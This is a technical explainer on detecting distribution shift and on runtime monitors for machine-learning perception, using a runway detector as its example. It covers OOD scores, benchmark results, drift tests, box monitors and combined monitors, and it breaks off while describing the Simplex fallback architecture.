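Testing whether new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, d, so the algorithm checks only the properties that matter for the type of classifier it is learning. One version compares the averages of the input variables and of products of up to k of them. If these averages closely match those of the training distribution, a classifier built from a polynomial of degree k will have a similar error on both distributions.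 Another version, for classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, uses the training data to locate the boundary very precisely, then checks that few of the new inputs fall in the narrow zone where its position is still uncertain.

The cost depends heavily on the type of classifier:

| Classifier | Training distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the origin | Bell curve and similar shapes | Polynomial in d/ε |
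| Any flat boundary | Bell curve | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision tree of size s | Every string of +1s and −1s equally likely | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex region | Bell curve | At least 2^Ω(d) |

The last row is a proven lower bound. Without a change in distribution, learning a convex region to a fixed accuracy takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, so requiring the certificate makes the problem much harder.

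The certificate also has limits. The algorithm isn't given the correct answers for the new inputs, so the basic guarantee assumes that one classifier of the chosen type is right on both the old data and the new. If none is, the permitted error grows with the lowest combined error any such classifier achieves on the two. Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. An algorithm can also meet both conditions but reject a harmless change, such as slightly brighter images, because the conditions don't require it to accept unless the distributions are identical.

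*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks, with a polynomial-time algorithm for some networks with a single hidden layer. Runway detectors are far larger. The ones that Zouzou and colleagues tested take colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers each. Comparing just the products of pairs of these numbers would mean computing about 755 billion averages. Engineers who need to recognise unfamiliar images in flight therefore use methods that need much less computation but come without such a guarantee.

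## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Most of these less demanding methods score how closely each input resembles the training data and reject inputs that score too low. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It appeals to developers because they can add it to a finished network without first listing everything that might go wrong.

### A score and a threshold

Let S(x) be the score of an input x, with higher values for more familiar inputs, and let λ be the threshold. The rule is

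accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, and otherwise reject it.

Developers usually set the threshold λ using held-out inputs from the training distribution. They commonly choose the value that accepts 95% of these inputs. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the detector also accepts.

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one, with ties counting half:

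AUROC = P(S(normal) > S(abnormal)) + ½ P(S(normal) = S(abnormal)).

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Published false-positive rates are easy to misread. The widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts abnormal inputs as the positives, so its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the abnormal ones. The rates below all use the earlier definition.

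### What the scores measure

A classifier's last layer produces a number z_c for each class c, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, S(x) = max p_c. It relies on the network giving its top class a lower probability when the input is unlike the training data.

ODIN, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) summarise it in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, adds two adjustments. It divides all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, which keeps the probabilities from bunching up near 100%. It also changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability, because this tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. If x′ is the altered image, the score is

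S(x) = max_c exp(z_c(x′)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x′)/T).

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives one image logits of 5 and 1, and another logits of 1 and −3. The maximum softmax probability is 98.2% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy scores are 5.02 and 1.02, so this score can separate an image with strong evidence for "cat" from one with little evidence for either animal.

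Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers e(x) that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

S(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) V⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The matrix V records how much the features vary in the training data and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

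This works best when each class forms a single rounded cluster. The nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the k-th closest training example:

S(x) = −‖e(x) − e(k-th nearest example)‖.

In exchange, the software has to store the features of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory and can expose private training data to attackers.

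Generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, offer two more scores. Some can calculate a likelihood p(x) for an image, and the score is log p(x). Others corrupt the image and try to restore it, and the score is the negative of the reconstruction error. A model trained only on images of runways should restore an image of a forest badly.

### Why likelihood misleads

Likelihood can be a very poor measure of how familiar an input is, even though it seems the most direct one. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

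One reason is that the most likely single outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nobody would expect to see it. Similarly, a very plain image can have a high likelihood even though it looks nothing like the training photographs.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason. To decide whether an input is abnormal, a detector needs the ratio

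p(x | abnormal) / p(x | normal),

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives the highest likelihood to inputs near 0, which yields an AUROC of about 86%. A model that wrongly places the normal data far to the left yields 92%, because it ranks inputs by how far right they are, and that is how the two groups differ. The worse model of the data is the better detector.

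Reconstruction can be inaccurate and slow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares methods on nine pairings of normal and abnormal image collections. A method that restores images with a diffusion model had an average AUROC of 74.2% and required 350 network runs per image. On one pairing it scored 39%, which is worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance on the features of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model, averaged 99.0% with one run per image.

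### Near and distant shifts

Benchmarks distinguish near shifts, where the abnormal images resemble the normal ones, from far shifts. Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as normal data, with small photographs of other objects as the near test sets and digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as the far ones. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the near sets show other kinds of object and the far sets include plants and textures. The table gives AUROC in percent for ordinary classifiers.

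| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (removes and rescales some features first) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

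Near shifts are harder to detect with every score. On ImageNet, this is partly because the researchers sorted the test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them. But they sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets by content, and the near ones were still harder.

The rankings change with the dataset and the distance of the shift. Excluding ASH, maximum softmax probability ranks first on the near ImageNet sets and fourth on the far ones, while nearest neighbours ranks fourth on the near sets and first on the far ones. ASH ranks first on ImageNet and last on CIFAR-10. Rankings also change between individual test sets. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reproduces results for a 200-class version of ImageNet in which ODIN beats maximum softmax probability on plants, 94.4% to 92.8%, but loses on the hardest near set, 77.2% to 80.4%.

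A detector's performance also depends on the network it is used with. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that shared an architecture and ImageNet training data but were trained by different methods. The kind of abnormal data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. Detection improved as network accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard training method, and declined slightly above that. Some of the techniques that make newer networks more accurate also move their features closer together, which reduces the separation between normal and abnormal inputs. A developer who retrains a network to make it more accurate therefore has to test the detector again.

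Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on the near ImageNet sets, and better features explain much of its recovery since then. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested recent variants that first scale every feature vector to the same length. These were the best of 21 detectors for six of the eight networks tested.

The study's main contribution is a harder test, built from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 such images. For the most accurate network in the study, the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance was 1.2% on a set of plants, 16.9% on a carefully cleaned near set and 65.0% on the mislabelled images. Each figure is for the detector that did best on that set, and the best detector varied between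 sets. An engineer who has to choose a detector before seeing the abnormal inputs should therefore expect higher false-positive rates. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images and calls the false-positive rates on it "prohibitively high".

Detectors also reject images that the classifier might handle well. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, stylised and newly collected pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the normal test data. The AUROC of most detectors on the near out-of-distribution sets then fell by more than 10 points, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. If an operating-envelope declaration permits some blur, the boundary set by this detector would not match the declared one.

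### How many alarms are true

A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs rejects one normal input in twenty, however good the detector is. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is abnormal and the detector catches 90% of those. Among 100,000 inputs there are

- 100 abnormal inputs, of which it rejects 90;
- 99,900 normal inputs, of which it rejects 4,995.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of abnormal inputs, d the share of those that the detector catches and a the share of normal inputs that it rejects,

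share of true alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

If one input in ten were abnormal, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how common abnormal inputs are.

Moving the threshold to raise the share of true alarms makes the detector miss more abnormal inputs. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of abnormal inputs while rejecting 5% of normal ones has an AUROC of 98%, which would count as excellent on most benchmarks. To make half of this detector's alarms true when one input in 1,000 is abnormal, the developer has to accept about 99.97% of normal inputs, and the detector then catches only 31% of abnormal ones. The threshold is also hard to set that precisely, because only about three in 10,000 normal inputs score below it.

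An aircraft using the runway detector covers the final three nautical miles in about 77 seconds at 140 knots. A camera taking ten pictures a second would produce 770 images in that time, and a 95% threshold would reject an average of about 38 of them on a normal landing. Neighbouring images are similar, so the rejections would probably cluster, with many on some landings and none on others.

The developer can measure the false-alarm rate, a, on normal data and state it in a declaration. But the share of inputs that are abnormal, π, depends on where customers use the system, and the detection rate, d, depends on abnormal inputs that the developer may never have seen. A claim such as "detects 90% of unfamiliar inputs" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which unfamiliar inputs were tested.

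### When detection cannot be learned

Collecting more normal data does not always help. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that in some situations no algorithm can learn to detect abnormal inputs from normal examples alone. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough normal examples, can get as close as desired to the best available rule for every permitted combination of normal and abnormal data.

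An example with overlapping normal and abnormal inputs shows the difficulty. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and half the readings in use are abnormal. In one plant the abnormal readings all lie between 90 and 100, and in another they all lie between 0 and 10. The best rule for each plant rejects that plant's abnormal range and errs on 5% of readings, the normal ones that fall in that range. But the training data contain only normal readings, so they are the same for both plants however many are collected, and an algorithm has to produce the same rule for both. If the rule rejects both ranges, it errs on 10% of readings in each plant. If it rejects only one, it errs on 55% of readings in the plant whose abnormal readings lie in the other range.

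Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is not enough, because the two could still lie arbitrarily close together. But if they are always more than a known distance τ apart, it works to accept an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. This rule never accepts an abnormal input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as the training set grows. It is the nearest-neighbour score with k =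 1 and a threshold of −τ.

If the normal inputs also fit in a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the result is more useful for a few flight parameters than for raw pixels. The result also gives a theoretical reason why far shifts are easier to detect than near ones. The developer still has to justify τ, which is a claim about abnormal inputs that normal data cannot confirm.

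### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to the scores people actually use. A classifier learns only the features required to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the trained classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing, because training had never required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

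One study measured how much information the features contain by training a separate classifier on the features of both normal and abnormal images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest vision model tested, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a near ImageNet shift, and the ordinary detectors did worse. Mahalanobis distance fell short of the classifier partly because it counts many features that are irrelevant to the shift. Keeping only the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but a selection that helped with one kind of abnormal image made detection worse for others.

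Scores based on a network's confidence work poorly when the network is unsure about normal images. Such scores separated normal photographs of several objects from abnormal images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Averaging many networks or using Bayesian methods does not solve this, because those methods measure doubt about the right label, and much of that doubt disappears as the normal training data grow.

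Some poor results have a simpler cause, which is an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds that one near-shift benchmark had included a training class among its abnormal images. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this as an addition to the argument of Li and colleagues, and a benchmark error cannot explain the dog example.

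Another reply is to give the network some abnormal examples during training, a method called outlier exposure. The network learns to assign equal probabilities to all classes when it sees one of them. It minimises

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where ℓ is the usual training loss, x a normal image with label y, x′ an outlier, u the equal probabilities, and α the weight given to the outliers. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, this raised the near-shift AUROC on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 80.3% for maximum softmax probability to 88.3%. The training outliers resembled one of the near test sets. On far shifts, several methods that used no outliers did better.

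Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by over 10% on corrupted or restyled images of the known classes, which a useful system should still recognise. They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

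These results suggest a narrower task, which is to detect particular shifts that the developer has named. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested something close to this with models that compare images with written labels. If a(x, t) measures how well image x matches label t, the score is

S(x) = Σ a(x, permitted labels) / (Σ a(x, permitted labels) + Σ a(x, excluded labels)).

Averaged over eight models, the best scores without excluded labels let through 77.8% of the 655 difficult images. When a language model supplied 20 similar but excluded categories for each permitted class, the figure fell to 58.6%. With the correct names of the objects in the test images, it fell to 13.8% on average and 6.0% for the best model. This last method can't be used on unknown inputs because it requires knowing what they contain, but it shows that the models could already tell most of these objects apart when given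 their names.

Li and colleagues' argument is convincing against detectors meant to recognise anything unfamiliar, but much weaker against a declaration that names its exclusions, such as fog, a vehicle on the runway or the painted crosses that mark a closed runway. The developer can collect examples of each, train a detector for them and measure how many it misses, counting tests in the same way as for any other performance promise. The detector may still miss a shift that nobody listed, the same gap an unlisted parameter leaves in a flight envelope. A general OOD score can be used alongside the detector as an extra precaution, without a promised detection rate, but a low score does not mean that the model's answer is wrong.

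### Testing a batch for drift

Besides checking each input alone, developers can compare a whole batch, such as a week's images, with reference data from training. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OOD detection, which looks for individual problem inputs, from drift detection, which looks for a lasting change in the data.

Batch tests and checks on individual images differ most when a change is small and widespread. Suppose a detector rejects the darkest 5% of images, and a dirty lens then darkens every image by a tenth of the usual standard deviation in brightness. If brightness follows a bell curve, the share of rejected images rises only to 6.1%, so nearly all the affected images pass. A batch test can detect the change by comparing the batch's average brightness with the usual average. But a single image of a crane on the runway barely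 alters the statistics of a batch of 1,000, so only a check on individual images has much chance of catching it.

Batch tests are usually two-sample tests. They start from the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution and raise an alarm if the samples differ more than chance would easily explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that lie below any given value. If 40% of the reference images but 55% of this week's are darker than some level, the gap there is 15 percentage points. With a very large reference set, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time if its limit is

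1.36 / √n,

where n is the batch size. This is 13.6 points for 100 images and 1.4 points for 10,000.

An image contains too many numbers to test one by one. Kernel tests compare whole inputs instead, using a function k that measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = (average k within sample A) + (average k within sample B) − 2 × (average k between A and B).

The maximum mean discrepancy between two samples is close to zero if inputs resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own. Each input can also be reduced to fewer numbers before the samples are compared. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several ways of doing this in 2019 and found that two-sample tests worked best when they used the outputs of an already trained classifier instead of the pixels.

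How large a batch has to be depends mainly on the size of the change. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations in an average nine times out of ten, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a large reference set, a test needs about

n = 10.5 / δ²

independent inputs. That is 11 for a shift of one standard deviation, about 1,050 for a tenth and 105,000 for a hundredth. The thousand images that would reveal the dirty lens therefore have to come from many different landings.

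Large batches make even trivial changes statistically significant. Monitoring many quantities also adds alarms. If a developer tests 100 measurements at the 5% level, about five will raise a false alarm on every batch. Testing each at 0.05% instead keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but roughly doubles the batch size needed to detect the same change. Leest and colleagues report that engineers who use two-sample tests without knowledge of the application get too many alerts and tire of them.

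A true alarm also does not identify what caused the change. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. Visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale, which would require retraining the model. It could also be a change in the data format that has corrupted the input. The test result is the same in each case, so engineers have to check campaign dates, market news and error logs to find the cause.

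A model can also fail because of concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. If interest rates rise, for example, the same houses may sell for less, and a model that estimates prices from floor area and location will then overestimate them. Developers often monitor inputs and predictions because the correct answers are not yet available, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. To detect the change in house prices, they would have to wait for sales and compare the sale prices with the model's estimates.

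## Monitors aimed at the model's errors, and what several monitors achieve together

Anyone relying on the runway detector needs to know whether its box is right, and an unfamiliar image is only a rough sign that it is wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a runtime monitor by how many of the model's errors it rejects. They call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

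### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

In their view, OOD detection is a substitute for the real goal of catching the model's errors. Researchers adopted it in the belief that a network has learned what its training data contain. A substitute is useful when the goal itself is hard to measure, but a developer with labelled test data can run the model and count how many of its errors the monitor catches.

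Guérin and colleagues measured how much the two goals differ by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They knew which images were abnormal, so they could reject exactly those. They used three collections of small images as normal data and paired each with nine abnormal sets. Three of the nine showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 test cases.

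When the abnormal images showed new objects, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share of errors on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly.

Even 93% is too optimistic if abnormal inputs are rare in use. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6.3% of ordinary test images. Given 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of new objects, it makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. With the same ordinary images but only 100 images of new objects, it makes 730 errors and the detector catches 14%. The other 630 errors occur on ordinary images, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

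Which monitor looks best also depends on the goal. Of six real monitors, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this did not show in the tests on unfamiliar images. Later work such as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) has adopted the error-based definition.

Testing monitors against the model's errors still leaves some arbitrary choices. Guérin and colleagues want the test data to include abnormal inputs as well as ordinary ones, so someone has to decide which abnormal inputs to include and how many.

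### How a box monitor works

Outside-the-Box comes from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. It relies on the observation that images of the same class produce similar activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output, in the layers near the end of the network. The procedure is:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the activations in a late layer, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
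2. Sort the records by class and divide each class into groups of similar records.
3. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.
4. In use, compare the activations for a new image with the boxes of the class that the network predicts. Accept the prediction if they lie inside at least one box, and otherwise reject it.

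In an example from the paper, the layer has two neurons, and four training images of one class give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the prediction when the activations are (0.45, 0.50) and rejects it when they are (0.45, 0.60). It would also accept (0.52, 0.45), a corner of the box far from most of the training images. Dividing each class into groups reduces the empty space inside the boxes.

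The check needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box, and the software doesn't have to store the training examples. In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) fitted box monitors to a network that detects objects in driving scenes. On one dataset, the monitor added 0.3 milliseconds to a running time of 40.8 milliseconds.

A single odd training image can greatly enlarge a box. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each neuron a range that holds about 95% of a group's values, and rejects an image only if too many neurons fall outside their ranges. When set to accept 90% of correctly classified images, the monitor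 caught 22% of the errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 50% of those on ordinary traffic signs. Rejecting images at random would have caught 10%.

The original monitor gives only a yes or no. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many values lie outside the nearest box, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold. On CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 90.7% for near shifts, level with the nearest-neighbour score, and 94.5% for far shifts, slightly ahead of it. These figures measure how well the score recognises unfamiliar images, so they don't show how many of the model's errors it would catch.

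### Ensembles and checks over time

An ensemble monitor runs several separately trained networks on the same image and rejects the image if their answers differ too much. Monte Carlo dropout does something similar with one network by running it repeatedly, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off. Both methods need several runs per image, whereas a box monitor uses the activations from the run that produced the answer. Networks trained on the same images may also give the same wrong answer, in which case the ensemble monitor doesn't detect the error.

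Consistency checks use knowledge of how the scene should look or change. For example, an aircraft flying at 140 knots with a camera that takes ten pictures a second moves about 7 metres between pictures. Two nautical miles from the runway, this makes the runway look about 0.2% larger in each new picture. If the detector's box grows by 30% from one picture to the next, at least one of the two boxes is wrong. Dario and colleagues note that such checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge. The checks also can't detect a steady mistake, such as following a taxiway instead of the runway throughout the descent.

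### Three monitors on the runway detector

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor checks the declared operating conditions, usually with fixed rules. An OOD monitor examines only the input, and an OMS monitor examines the model's activations or outputs. Under this definition, many published OOD scores, including energy and Mahalanobis distance, are used for OMS monitoring. An unusual activation may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

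The runway experiment uses one monitor of each type, and an image has to pass all three:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. The experiment took these values from the dataset's records.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. The idea comes from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, who tested it on a drone that looks for people on a landing pad.
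- The OMS monitor is a box monitor. It uses values from the network's last layer before the output, recorded for correct runway detections in the training images.

The first two monitors can reject an image before the network runs.

Dario and colleagues compared the monitors with three measures:

- safety gain = (images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / (all images);
- residual hazard = (images that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / (all images);
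- availability cost = (images that the model gets right and the monitor rejects) / (all images).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines both measures. The general definitions weight each error by its consequences, so overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than overlooking one on the road. In the runway experiment, every error counts the same.

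On the 2,212 uncorrupted test images, the three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, reducing the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily (an availability cost of 0.311).

Dario and colleagues do not report how often the detector is wrong on the images the monitors accept, so the last two columns of this table are calculated from their published figures. The other columns give the number of images per 1,000.

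| Monitors | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Share of accepted images that are wrong | Share of rejected images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Box | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% | 21.2% |
| ODD and box | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% | 26.7% |
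| OOD and box | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% | 23.8% |

The three monitors accept 592 of 1,000 images, and the detector is wrong on 105 of these. An accepted answer is therefore wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The residual hazard fell by half mainly because the monitors rejected so many images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced it to about 0.120.

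The box monitor is clearly better than chance, since the model is wrong on 38% of the images the monitor rejects, compared with 20.2% of all images. For the ODD and OOD monitors, the figure is so close to 20.2% that the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejects another 131 images per 1,000 but barely changes the model's error rate on the accepted images.

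Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types of monitor are complementary, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Together they caught 97 errors per 1,000 images, and the separate gains add up to 127. But three monitors with the same individual catch rates would catch about 102 if their decisions were independent. The result therefore shows that the monitors seldom catch the same errors, but not that each type catches a different kind of error.

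The loss of availability looks less serious when measured against the declaration. About half of it, 159 images per 1,000, is correct answers from outside the landing cone, where the maker promises nothing. Inside the cone, where the approach is permitted, the OOD and box monitors still reject 203 of 795 images, about one in four, and the model's answer is wrong on 51 of those 203.

### Corrupted images

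The OOD monitor is much more useful when the image is corrupted. Dario and colleagues made 15 altered copies of the test set, applying five types of corruption at three strengths each. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes. The table gives percentages for the strongest setting, calculated from the published results.

| Corruption | Images that the detector gets wrong | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Errors caught by box monitor | Correct answers rejected by OOD monitor |
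|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% | 27% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 20% | 73% |
| Pixel noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% |

Averaged over all 15 copies, the OOD monitor caught 82% of the errors and the box monitor caught 19%. The OOD monitor caught so many because it rejected nearly everything in the worst conditions, and in five copies it rejected every image. In each copy, the model was wrong on the rejected images about as often as on the average image, or less often, so the monitor did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

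Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. Rejecting foggy images also matches the declaration, which excludes fog, even though the detector still gets 71% of the foggiest images right. The result for pixel noise is more valuable because nobody had listed noise among the excluded conditions, yet the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of images even at the weakest noise setting. Simple image statistics can therefore protect against some conditions that people overlook when they write a declaration.

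Monitors don't protect against all of the model's errors. At the middle setting of frosted blur, the detector's error rate was almost twice its normal level, but the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as on the uncorrupted set, and caught only 16% of the errors.

The box monitor performed worst on noise. At the middle noise setting, the detector was wrong on 60% of all images but on only 20% of those the monitor rejected, so the detector was probably right about a rejected image. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway.

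How useful each monitor is therefore depends on how often the camera fails. Suppose one image in 20 has the strongest noise and the rest are like the uncorrupted test images. Without monitors, the detector is wrong on 23.3% of images. It is wrong on 21.5% of accepted images with the box monitor, 19.9% with the OOD monitor and 18.0% with both. On uncorrupted images alone, the box monitor did better than the OOD monitor.

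### How far the runway results generalise

The experiment's 70% overlap threshold is strict, since most applications require only 50%. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an overlap of 67%, so it counts as an error here but would usually count as correct. Some of the errors are therefore runways that the detector found but located imprecisely, and their activations may look normal. With a looser threshold, the same detections would produce a lower residual hazard and a greater loss of availability, because some of the rejected images would now count as correct.

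The strict threshold makes sense if later stages need an accurate box to calculate the aircraft's position. But the three measures then count a slightly misplaced box the same as a missed runway. A developer could report the two kinds of error separately, or weight them as the general definitions allow.

The components were also simple. The detector was a small YOLOv5 network fine-tuned on images of just 22 runways, and the OOD monitor checked its four image properties one at a time. Dario and colleagues chose this method to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge that the availability achieved is too low for safety-critical use. Better monitors might separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But the box monitor's result is probably not a fluke. The monitor caught 20% of the errors while rejecting 8% of the correct answers, which is close to what Hashemi and colleagues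 found on CIFAR-10.

A better detector would be harder to monitor because a smaller share of alarms would be correct. If the detector were wrong on only 1% of images and the box monitor kept the same two rates, about one alarm in 42 would be correct, and the error rate among accepted images would fall only from 1% to about 0.9%.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Each test image shows exactly one runway, so the detector's reported recall of 0.781 means it missed the runway in 21.9% of images, but the reported error rate is 20.2%. This 1.7-point gap is about two-thirds the size of the improvement from 20.2% to 17.7%, so that improvement is best treated as approximate.

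All of these tests treat images one at a time, so they don't show how rejections would be spread over a landing. An aircraft might cope with scattered rejections by relying on the images in between, but a long run of rejections could end the approach. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends evaluating monitors within the complete system. Engineers can simulate the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous situations it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

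## Handing over to a safe fallback

If a monitor rejects the runway detector's box two miles from the runway, the aircraft is still descending, so something else has to fly the approach or break it off. Runtime assurance is the engineering term for an architecture that arranges this handover.

### The Simplex architecture

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. It has four parts:

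- a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network;
- a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor that watches the vehicle, the first controller's commands, or both;
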